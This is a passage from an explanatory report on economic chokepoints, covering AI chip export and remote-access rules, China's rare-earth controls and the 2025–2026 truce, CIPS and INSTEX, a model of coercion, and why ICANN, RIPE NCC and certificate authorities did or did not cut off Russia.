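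Smugglers also bring AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle figure is higher than the licensed sales of the 2026 quarter, but the range is too wide for a reliable comparison. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, of diverting some to China. Huang told Congress that he didn't recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

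China's own chips now make up much of its supply. Huawei reportedly planned to produce up to 1.6 million silicon dies for its AI processors in 2026. Its leading model uses two, so that would be enough for about 800,000 processors, each less powerful than an H200. If Huawei came close to that target, it probably supplied more processors to mainland companies that year than Nvidia did under licence. American controls have made AI computing scarcer in China, but by late 2026 the Chinese government's restrictions were also limiting the supply of H200s.

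### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, American law mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent chips over the internet that they could not buy. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and legally rent them to a customer in Beijing that could not have imported them.

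An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this business. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. AI companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of such chips.

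Data centres can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips, even if its owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

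The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file regular reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to buy chips that an American competitor operating in Malaysia can buy without one.

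BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the terms may still change. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

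## How do targets respond, and does use wear a chokepoint out?

Countries under American economic pressure have copied American methods and found ways to avoid the pressure. China has done both. In 2025 it wrote its own controls on foreign-made goods, then postponed them in a deal in which the United States suspended one of its own rules. The alternatives to the dollar are still small, but even a small alternative can weaken a chokepoint if the alternative's owners are willing to serve the target.

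### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The order, *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), also covers alloys, compounds and some magnets that contain them.

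Within weeks Ford ran short of magnets and temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer, and Raytheon had to look for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. The Trump administration then agreed to scale back its tariffs in return for easier access to supplies. Fishman explains that the pressure cost China little because it earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium alone would cost the United States more than $600 billion. Ford's closure is better evidence of how quickly the controls hurt, because neodymium itself was not one of the seven metals. The order did cover neodymium magnets containing terbium or dysprosium.

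Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, dates the "true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence" to the framework deal between the two countries that June. The United States, which had used chokepoints against others for over two decades, now had to bargain with a country that was using them against it.

### The Affiliates Rule and Nexperia

Companies on the Entity List could often buy restricted goods through subsidiaries that the list didn't name. At the end of September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of a distributor and another owned 25%, the rule covered the distributor. Exporters therefore had to find out who owned each of their customers.

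One company it covered was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On September 30, the Dutch government took power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared the loss of technology and production to China. China responded in early October by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. China began allowing exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order soon afterward. Packaging is one of the least advanced steps in chipmaking, but carmakers could not replace the factory's supply within a few weeks.

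### Foreign goods with a trace of Chinese material

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced that it would also control some goods made in other countries. Suppose a Japanese company makes an electric motor that sells for $200, and the motor's magnets contain $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required the company to get a Chinese licence to ship the motor to Germany, because the dysprosium makes up 0.5% of the motor's value and the threshold was 0.1%. Under the usual American de minimis threshold of 25%, the motor could contain up to $50 of controlled American content without needing a US licence.

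The law firm Jones Day, in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), describes the notice as a Chinese version of both the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule. The main terms compare as follows.

| | American rules | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Content test | Usually more than 25% of a product's value, or 10% for a few destinations | 0.1% or more |
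| Technology test | Foreign goods made with specified American technology or equipment | Foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Products | Depends on the version; almost anything for some listed buyers | Certain magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing the magnets |
| Destination | Mostly specified countries or listed buyers | Anywhere outside mainland China |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered from 50% ownership by the Affiliates Rule | Covered from 50% ownership |

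The Chinese notice covered fewer products than the widest American rules but many more destinations. A Taiwanese factory needs an American licence only for certain customers, whereas the Japanese motor maker would have needed a Chinese licence to sell anywhere abroad except mainland China. The range of products was also broader than it looks. Chipmakers use sputtering targets (plates of very pure material) to coat silicon with thin films, and the motors in their machines contain rare-earth magnets.

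MOFCOM planned to refuse nearly all licences for foreign military users and to decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, advanced memory chips, or AI with possible military uses. Each supplier would also have had to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content. Officials in Beijing would have learned from licence applications which foreign companies depended on Chinese rare earths and who bought their products, so this tool too could have had a panopticon effect. The newsletter Geopolitechs relayed a report that ASML was preparing for the re-export clause and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

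Chinese lawmakers had prepared for this well before the tariff dispute. Geopolitechs traces the notice to Article 49 of export-control regulations that China published in October 2024. China's official justification also closely resembled the American one for the Affiliates Rule. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, MOFCOM said that foreign organisations had been passing on rare earths that China had controlled since April, and that some had ended up in military use.

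### A truce until January 2027

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and agreed to postpone both sets of rules. China suspended Notice 61 on November 7, according to the regulatory database ChemRadar (2025). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule three days later, for one year. On November 9, 2026, both governments extended the pause by two months. The Affiliates Rule is on hold through January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and China's suspension runs to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

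China has separately suspended a near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The suspension now runs until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The content and technology tests in Notice 61 were due to start on December 1, 2025, but never took effect, so nobody knows whether a Japanese or German manufacturer would have asked Beijing for permission to sell to its own customers. China would have had no easy way to detect violations abroad, though it could have cut off a company it caught.

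The April 2025 controls are still in force, and the law firm Pillsbury lists them among the measures the truce left in place, so China can still slow deliveries of the seven metals by delaying licences.

Fishman also counts the easing of limits on Nvidia's AI chip sales among the American concessions. China's leverage may have contributed, but the administration had its own reasons to allow the sales, including its share of the revenue.

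### Ways around the dollar

China launched its main alternative to dollar clearing, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), in 2015. CIPS clears and settles payments in yuan, so it is closer to New York's CHIPS than to SWIFT. If the Turkish refiner in the earlier example paid the Dubai trader in yuan through CIPS, no American bank would handle the payment, so none could freeze it.

CIPS had 1,853 participants at the end of August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026). Of these, 211 were direct participants, and the rest used the system through them. About 5,300 banking institutions in 192 countries and regions made payments through it in some way.

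FXC Intelligence (2026) reported that the system handled a record average of 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) a day in March 2026, up 20% from a year earlier. The average then fell to 674 billion yuan (about $99 billion), less than 5% of CHIPS's daily average in early 2026.

SWIFT ranked the yuan fifth among payment currencies in August 2026, with 3.26% of global payments by value, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, ranks it third, with 6% to 7%. His figure includes CIPS and payments within banks, according to Ding's *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (2026). A fair ranking would also count dollar and euro payments made outside SWIFT.

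Whichever ranking is right, use of the yuan is growing quickly. According to the People's Bank of China, banks handled 64.1 trillion yuan of cross-border payments for customers in 2024, 22.6% more than in 2023. Yicai's *央行：上半年银行代客人民币跨境收付金额合计为42.4万亿元，同比增长21.4%* (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at 42.4 trillion, 21.4% more than in the first half of 2025. These totals include investments in shares and bonds as well as trade.

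China is also making its payment systems easier to join. Since February 2026, foreign banks have no longer needed a custodian bank in mainland China to connect directly to CIPS, according to China Daily. In June, 26 banks, including some that operate in Brazil, Qatar and Thailand, joined a new platform for cross-border payments in digital yuan (Li, 2026, *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform*).

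Fishman thinks China wants these projects as insurance, a system it could expand quickly if the United States cut it off. He thinks people misjudge them when they ask whether the yuan will replace the dollar. Daily volumes on CIPS show little about how well it would work after a cutoff. China's limits on moving money in and out of the country hold back ordinary use of the yuan, but they would matter less to a company that had lost all access to dollars.

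Russia has already had to switch currencies. Its central bank reported in late 2023 that the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had risen from 0.4% to about 35% in two years. In November 2025 the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said that roubles and yuan covered about 99% of trade with China. But switching did not prevent the payment delays of 2024, which affected even yuan payments because Chinese banks wanted to keep their accounts in New York.

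Many central banks have bought gold, which no foreign government can freeze if the owner keeps it at home. According to the World Gold Council, they bought more than 1,000 tonnes each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade, and about 860 tonnes in 2025. The freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022 probably encouraged some of them, but it cannot explain all the buying, since Poland, an American ally, bought the most in 2024 and 2025. Gold is a poor way to pay for imports, so it protects a country's savings much better than its trade.

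China's alternative to imported AI chips is domestic production. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang was arguing against export controls, and Nvidia later sold some H200s there, but Huawei's production plans for 2026 also suggest a shift to domestic chips. Beijing's own limits on the H200 have helped Huawei too, so American controls are only part of the reason Chinese companies have switched.

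### Why INSTEX failed

France, Germany and Britain founded INSTEX in January 2019 to keep some trade with Iran alive after the United States restored its sanctions. It matched payments for imports and exports so that no money had to move to or from Iran. Suppose a German company sold €500,000 of medicine to a buyer in Tehran, while a French company bought €500,000 of pistachios from an Iranian farm. The French importer would pay the German exporter through INSTEX, and the Iranian buyer of medicine would pay the pistachio farm through a partner organisation in Iran.

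INSTEX needed trade between Europe and Iran to be roughly balanced, because it paid European exporters with money from European importers. European companies had stopped buying Iranian oil for fear of American sanctions, and Europe bought little else from Iran, so there was not enough money to pay the exporters. INSTEX also limited itself at first to food, medicine and medical devices, which American law already allowed. Companies with American customers had little reason to use a channel that might attract the Treasury's attention, and those without them could often find a small bank to handle the payment.

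INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in early 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran may well have been holding out for oil sales and proper banking links, which INSTEX could not provide. The underlying problem was that European governments could not protect companies that used the new payment route from losing business in the United States.

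### What leaving costs

Coercion works only as long as the target loses less by obeying than by leaving. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this limit in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their "hegemon" is a country that can cut foreign companies off from something it controls, such as a payment system. Other governments first decide how far to let their companies rely on that system. The hegemon then makes its demands, and each company accepts or refuses.

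Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year with access to the hegemon's system and $70 million with only the local one. It will accept demands that cost it up to $30 million a year, whether these are payments or political concessions, such as dropping a sanctioned customer. If its government improves the local system so that the bank could earn $85 million there, that limit falls to $15 million. The hegemon can increase its power by making its own system more useful or the local one less useful.

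In the basic version of the model, the hegemon always demands as much as it can. The bank then ends up with $70 million even if it stays, so its government loses nothing by banning the hegemon's system. A ban also helps the local system, which works better when more banks use it. Every government reasons this way, so the hegemon ends up with no power.

Clayton and colleagues describe a "fragmentation doom loop" in which each departure makes a shared system less useful and gives the remaining members another reason to leave. This is bad for everyone, since they all lose the benefits of the shared system. Clayton and colleagues call complete separation an extreme result, and in their more general model governments reduce their dependence without ending it.

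A hegemon can do better by limiting its own demands. If it binds itself to take no more than $10 million, the bank keeps $90 million and its government has a reason to let it stay, so the hegemon collects $10 million instead of nothing. The economists prove that, in their basic model, a low enough limit always leaves the hegemon better off than no limit. They suggest that powerful countries accept international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly for this reason.

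The proof assumes that other countries believe the promise, but it is hard for the United States to convince them after abandoning the Iran nuclear agreement. According to Fishman, every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor.

### Why ten percentage points can matter

The same model can be used to measure how much power a hegemon loses when a rival appears. Let *s* be the share of a country's imported financial services that the hegemon controls. If the hegemon withdraws them, the cost of the bundle of imported services rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power 1/(σ − 1), where σ measures how easily buyers can swap one foreign supplier for another. In the simplest case, where companies split their spending between home and foreign services in fixed proportions, the percentage loss from a cutoff is proportional to ln(1/(1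 − *s*)).

| Share controlled | ln(1/(1 − share)) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.61 |
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 80% | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.11 |

A fall in control from 90% to 80% cuts the loss the hegemon can impose from 2.30 to 1.61, about 30%. For finance, Clayton and colleagues assume that home services are a slightly worse substitute for foreign ones than in this simple case, which puts the reduction between 30% and 34%. The rival gains much less power than the hegemon loses. If the rival grows from 10% to 20% of the market, the loss it can impose rises only from 0.11 to 0.22. A country can therefore become harder to coerce by moving a little of its business to China, without depending heavily on China.

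The economists estimate from 2019 data that the United States and its allies supplied many countries with more than 80% or 90% of their foreign financial services. The United States alone supplied less, so it depends on its allies for much of this power. If European banks stopped cooperating with American sanctions, the United States could lose far more of this power than it has lost to CIPS so far.

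But the formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers will serve the target. Chinese banks were an alternative for Russia in 2024, but many turned Russian customers away because they needed dollars themselves. A rival with 10% of the market may offer little protection if it depends on the hub too. China could avoid this problem by using banks with no American business, as it did with Bank of Kunlun for Iranian payments, but such banks are usually small.

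### Has use weakened the chokepoints?

There is good evidence for doubting that sanctions are undermining the dollar. In the three years after Western governments froze Russia's reserves, the dollar's share of international payments rose, according to Fishman. It gained at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen, whose governments had joined the freeze. The dollar's share of central bank reserves has fallen from about 71% around 2000 to 57%, but much of that decline came before the largest sanctions.

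Clayton and colleagues argue that even small rivals to the dollar matter, because a hegemon can lose much of its power while keeping most of its market share. That is a good reason not to measure power by the dollar's share alone. So far, though, the evidence from Russia suggests that existing alternatives reduce the harm from exclusion but don't eliminate it.

Fishman accepts that using a chokepoint encourages targets to stop depending on it, so he argues for using chokepoints selectively. He says a real chokepoint requires near-total control of a market, no quick substitutes, and much more harm to the target than to the country imposing the restriction. Surgical and protective masks failed this test in 2020. China supplied about three-quarters of American mask imports, and shortages were severe, but American factories quadrupled their production of N95 masks within a year. Access to the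 American market also falls short, because the United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports. This helps explain why Brazil and China had record exports in 2025 despite American tariffs.

He also advises against tightening restrictions a little at a time, as the EU did with its SWIFT ban on Russia, because targets adapt between steps. His advice would mean fewer but harsher sanctions, and he wants Congress to require its approval for sanctions on more parts of the economy.

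In an October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan argue that governments have a deeper problem than choosing targets badly. As Farrell summarises it, each government counts the chokepoints it controls and those others could use against it, but thinks too little about what happens when every government does the same. They call the result the "economic security dilemma", a term Farrell credits to David Bulman and Matt Ferchen.

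The events of autumn 2025 fit this account well. American officials saw the Affiliates Rule as a way to stop evasion, but it gave China a reason to announce controls that could have disrupted factories worldwide. The truce that followed also supports an older argument for interdependence, because both governments backed down once they saw how much they could hurt each other. But neither repealed its rule, and both have continued to reduce their dependence on the other.

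How quickly a chokepoint wears out depends on what the target must replace. Dollar clearing is especially durable because a new payment system is of little use until many banks join, whereas a rare-earth refinery is useful even if nobody else builds one. Mining projects typically take nine years to start production, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has predicted that the United States can break China's hold in two. In July 2025, three months after China's first controls, the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The Trump administration has since proposed a trade zone with the EU, Japan and other allies that would set price floors for critical minerals. Even a few non-Chinese refineries could greatly reduce China's leverage, for the same reason that a small rival to the dollar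 could reduce America's.

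## Why do some network operators refuse to cut countries off?

In the best-known refusals, the government that wanted the cutoff had no legal power over the operator. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine asked two organisations that coordinate the internet to disconnect Russia, and both refused in March. Companies that issue website certificates or sell software, however, had to consider American or European sanctions, and several cut off Russian-linked customers. SWIFT, dollar clearing and chip controls all ended in exclusion, so we can't learn from those cases alone what prevents it.

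### Ukraine's request

Suppose someone in Spain opens a site whose name ends in .ru. If their computer doesn't have the addresses of the servers that keep the .ru directory, it gets them from one of the internet's root servers. All root servers use copies of the same short file, the root zone. ICANN, a non-profit in California, maintains the records behind that file. If ICANN deleted the entry for .ru, computers around the world would gradually become unable to find .ru sites, though the sites would still be running.

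Four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic counterpart .рф and the old Soviet domain .su. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of sites using those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that these steps would hamper Russian propaganda and lead people to reliable information elsewhere.

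ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on March 2. In a letter reproduced in full in OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022), he wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". ICANN's role in country domains is mostly to check requests from authorised people in the country concerned, and its policies do not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. Independent operators run the root servers, and other companies issue the certificates. Marby also warned of "devastating and permanent effects" on trust. If ICANN deleted .ru, every other country would learn that its domain depended on ICANN's political judgement. SWIFT had a similar worry about its members in 2012.

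ICANN also had no way to remove a single propaganda site, because a Russian organisation keeps the directory for .ru. It could only have removed every .ru site, including those of hospitals and critics of the war. *Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) found that about 70% of Russian domains already had their websites hosted entirely in Russia, and the government had been promoting root servers under its own control. People in Moscow might therefore have kept their access to Russian websites while Ukrainians and Russian exiles lost theirs.

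Fedorov also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members. RIPE NCC is the Amsterdam registry that records which networks hold which internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. In RIPE NCC's reply (2022), dated March 10, managing director Hans Petter Holen said it had no mandate to do so under Dutch law and its community's policies. Network operators consult the registry but decide for themselves where to send traffic, so deleting the entries would probably have had no immediate effect on traffic in Russia. It would also have made it harder for operators, including those who wanted to block Russian networks, to tell where traffic came from.

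These refusals are weaker evidence of independence than they look, because neither organisation was defying a government that could punish it. SWIFT, too, described itself as neutral in early 2012, then obeyed the EU within days of a binding decision. In a 2022 resolution, RIPE NCC's board said that war should not affect "the means to communicate", but it promised only "all lawful steps" to keep serving every member, so it could still cut members off if Dutch or EU law required it.

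### ICANN and the US government

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone's records under a contract with the US Commerce Department. Department officials had to approve each change before Verisign, an American company, entered it. Other governments disliked this arrangement. According to Farrell and Newman, the EU seemed ready in 2005 to join non-democratic countries in moving authority over domain names to a conventional international organisation, and the United States strongly opposed the move.

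The pressure returned in 2012. A year later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's internet surveillance. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, attributes ICANN's move away from US government control largely to the distrust that followed. The Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN end at the start of October 2016, over objections from Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans that the United States was giving away the internet. American use of the panopticon effect had therefore helped end Washington's formal role at a possible chokepoint.

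The change probably made little difference to the outcome in 2022. ICANN is still subject to American law, and Verisign still publishes the root zone under an agreement with the Commerce Department. But officials no longer approve each edit to the zone, so they would need some other legal basis to order a deletion. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, and those outside the United States, such as RIPE NCC, could refuse to use an altered file.

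The closest thing to a test came when victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea asked American courts to make ICANN hand over those countries' domains. The US government sided with ICANN, and a federal appeals court refused the request in August 2016, partly because of the harm to other people who relied on the domains.

The US government also wanted Russians to stay online, and in April 2022 the Treasury issued a licence that exempted telecommunications and a range of internet services from its sanctions on Russia.

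### Watching without cutting off

This restraint never extended to surveillance. Under its PRISM programme, the NSA could compel American technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. It also copied traffic in bulk from the cables and exchanges of companies such as AT&T. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us" because so much of the world's traffic passed through the United States.

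Farrell and Newman explain that American officials did not cut countries off from the internet partly because they hoped an open internet would spread democracy. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations could hardly ask other governments to leave the internet alone while using it for coercion themselves, so they even wrote exceptions for communications technology into the sanctions on Iran. During the Iranian protests of 2009, an American official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have taken the site offline. The request was controversial, and officials did not publicly repeat it.

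The other reason is that the government had committed itself to leaving online business mostly unregulated, so it could not make Google or Amazon police their customers the way the Treasury makes New York's banks police theirs.

Events since 2022 count against this second explanation. Ordinary sanctions law applied to technology companies, and it led some of them to drop Russian customers without an order from a special internet regulator. The belief in an open internet may have mattered more, and the Treasury's licence of April 2022 suggests that it still had some influence.

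### Certificates that stop working

When a browser opens a bank's site, the site sends it a certificate, a small file confirming that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. A company called a certificate authority has signed the file with a secret key. The browser checks the signature against a list of authorities that its maker trusts. If the certificate has expired or its issuer isn't on the list, the browser warns the user or blocks the site. It may do the same if the authority has revoked (cancelled) the certificate.

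Each certificate names the sites it covers, so an authority can cut off one bank without affecting other Russian sites. It can either revoke the bank's certificate or let it expire and refuse to issue another.

Jonker and colleagues used public logs and internet scans to track what certificate authorities did between January and mid-May 2022. Six of the ten largest issuers for Russian domains stopped issuing certificates for them altogether. The researchers also identified 107 domains belonging to organisations under American or British sanctions, and counted how many of those domains' certificates each authority had revoked.

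| Authority | Certificates for sanctioned domains | Revoked | Share of all its Russian certificates revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 308 | 308 (100%) | 0.8% |
| Sectigo | 164 | 164 (100%) | 5.2% |
| GlobalSign | 905 | 23 (2.5%) | 1.7% |
| Let's Encrypt | about 16,000 | 196 (1.2%) | 0.06% |

Some site owners may have cancelled certificates themselves while trying out different authorities, so the smaller figures may not reflect sanctions. The figures for DigiCert and Sectigo, however, are hard to explain without sanctions.

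DigiCert and Let's Encrypt are both American and provide the same service, but DigiCert dropped all its sanctioned Russian customers while Let's Encrypt kept nearly all of its own. American law alone cannot explain the difference. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit project that gives certificates to anyone for free, may have read the law more generously or cared more about keeping sites secure. Hosting companies differed too. The American company Cloudflare chose to stay and kept 94% of its Russian domains, while 98% of the 164,000 Russian domains at Germany's Sedo had left by late May.

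Most Russian sites were barely affected when some certificate authorities left. Authorities issued about 115,000 certificates a day for Russian domains after the invasion, compared with 130,000 before, and Let's Encrypt's share rose from 92% to 99%. The authorities that had left did not clearly resume service after the Treasury's April licence. Their behaviour resembles banks' over-compliance with sanctions.

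Russia set up a state certificate authority in March 2022, but scans found only 170 of its certificates in use by mid-May. Anyone can create an authority, but it is hard to get one onto the browsers' lists of trusted authorities, which Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla control. Users can add the Russian authority by hand, but the state could then sign a false certificate for a foreign email service and read what they send. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned that Russia's stopgap "also enables spying on Russians".

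### The substitutes leave too

In 2022 RU-CENTER, Russia's leading seller of domain names, advised customers in sanctioned industries to buy certificates from GlobalSign, which it described as Japanese. GlobalSign has a Japanese owner but is a Belgian company, so EU sanctions bind it as they bind SWIFT. ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) reported that GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies on June 13, 2026. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reported that within days its list included more than 300 domains of 44 companies, among them Rosneft and Gazprombank.

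GlobalSign's Russian office blamed industry rules that took effect in May and required checks against sanctions lists. The Russian technology site OpenNet disputes this, saying the requirement dates from 2022. It suggests that GlobalSign had relied on a legal exception for services that protect the internet as a whole, and changed course when its lawyers or regulators decided that certificates were a commercial service.

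Let's Encrypt had tightened its terms nine days earlier. Users must now promise that they are not under sanctions, though Linuxiac's *Let’s Encrypt Certificate Rules Now Include U.S. Sanctions Warranties* points out that this is a legal promise, not an automatic block on whole countries. Let's Encrypt still refused some requests. The operator of a Russian company's mail server later reported in a support forum thread, *Certificate renewal issues. Forbidden by policy*, that Let's Encrypt had rejected the company's domain after years of routine renewals. Another user replied that the company was under American sanctions.

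Russia was badly prepared to lose foreign website certificates. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) examined about 165,000 .ru sites that June and found that Let's Encrypt covered 74% of them, GlobalSign 13%, and the Russian state authority just 17 sites. By August seven large Russian banks had switched to state certificates, which no mainstream browser trusts, according to TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026). Others tried a Greek authority, HARICA, and then China's TrustAsia. A Chinese authority has less to fear from Western sanctions, but its certificates are useful only while browser makers keep it on their lists of trusted authorities.

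### Nayara Energy's software

Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft soon suspended its services to the company, including email and cloud access. Nayara said it could no longer reach its own data despite holding "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Paying in advance did not protect Nayara's access, because the services ran through accounts that Microsoft controlled.

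Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian law nor its contract allowed the suspension. The court issued notice to Microsoft on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, just before the hearing. WorldECR (2025) reported that the court then closed the case and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The court therefore did not decide whether European sanctions could justify cutting off an Indian company in India.

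Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reported that Microsoft said it was holding talks with the EU about "service continuity". Microsoft may have restored the services because of the lawsuit, something it learned from European officials, or fear for its reputation with other Indian customers. The cutoff's effect on the refinery is also uncertain. Nayara reduced production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

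### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. "Legal authority" means that a government that sought the cutoff, or whose sanctions covered the target, could punish the operator.

| Case | Did the operator cut users off? | Legal authority over the operator | Could it exclude one user? | Cost to the operator | Substitutes for the target | Agreement among governing states |
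|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN, 2022 | No | None (Ukraine) | No, only a whole domain | High: loss of trust | Some inside Russia, few abroad | No joint demand; US favoured access |
| RIPE NCC, 2022 | No | None (Ukraine) | Yes | High: loss of trust | Networks could ignore the registry | No joint demand |
| DigiCert and Sectigo, 2022 | Yes | US | Yes | Low | Many | On sanctions, but US favoured access |
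| Let's Encrypt, 2022 | Rarely | US | Yes | Low | Several | On sanctions, but US favoured access |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Yes, then restored | EU, over its European business | Yes | One customer, plus a lawsuit | Few at short notice | No, only the EU had acted |
| SWIFT and Iran, 2012 | Yes | EU, with US pressure | Yes | Low | Poor | Yes |
| SWIFT and Iran, 2018 | Yes | US threat | Yes | Low, but politically awkward | Poor | No, EU opposed |
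| SWIFT and Russia, 2022 | Yes | EU | Yes | Low for SWIFT, higher for Europe | Other Russian banks | Yes, after two days |
| Dollar clearing | Yes | US | Yes, even one payment | Low | Poor | Not needed |
| Chip controls (TSMC and Huawei) | Yes | US, through equipment | Yes | High: 14% of revenue | Poor at first | Partial |

The clearest difference between operators that refused and those that cut users off is whether a government had legal authority over them. Ukraine had none over ICANN or RIPE NCC, while every operator that excluded someone had reason to fear at least one government. But Let's Encrypt kept most of its sanctioned users in 2022 even though a government had legal authority over it.

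Each of the other factors has an exception. RIPE NCC could have removed a single member and still refused on principle. TSMC gave up a major customer, so the prospect of losing business does not guarantee refusal. DigiCert cut off sites that could easily go elsewhere. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 despite EU objections, but Microsoft restored Nayara's services within days under conflicting pressure from European sanctions and an Indian lawsuit. Perhaps operators caught between governments follow the one that can hurt them more, but two cases are too few to establish that.

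We can't conclude much about five factors from ten rows. Even if each factor were only a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, so most would have no case. The rows are also not independent, since SWIFT appears three times and most of them involve American law. The table also leaves out cutoffs and refusals that nobody publicised. The most informative case would be an American order to ICANN to delete a country's domain, but the US government has not given one.

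## Have legal limits and expiry dates kept these powers narrow?

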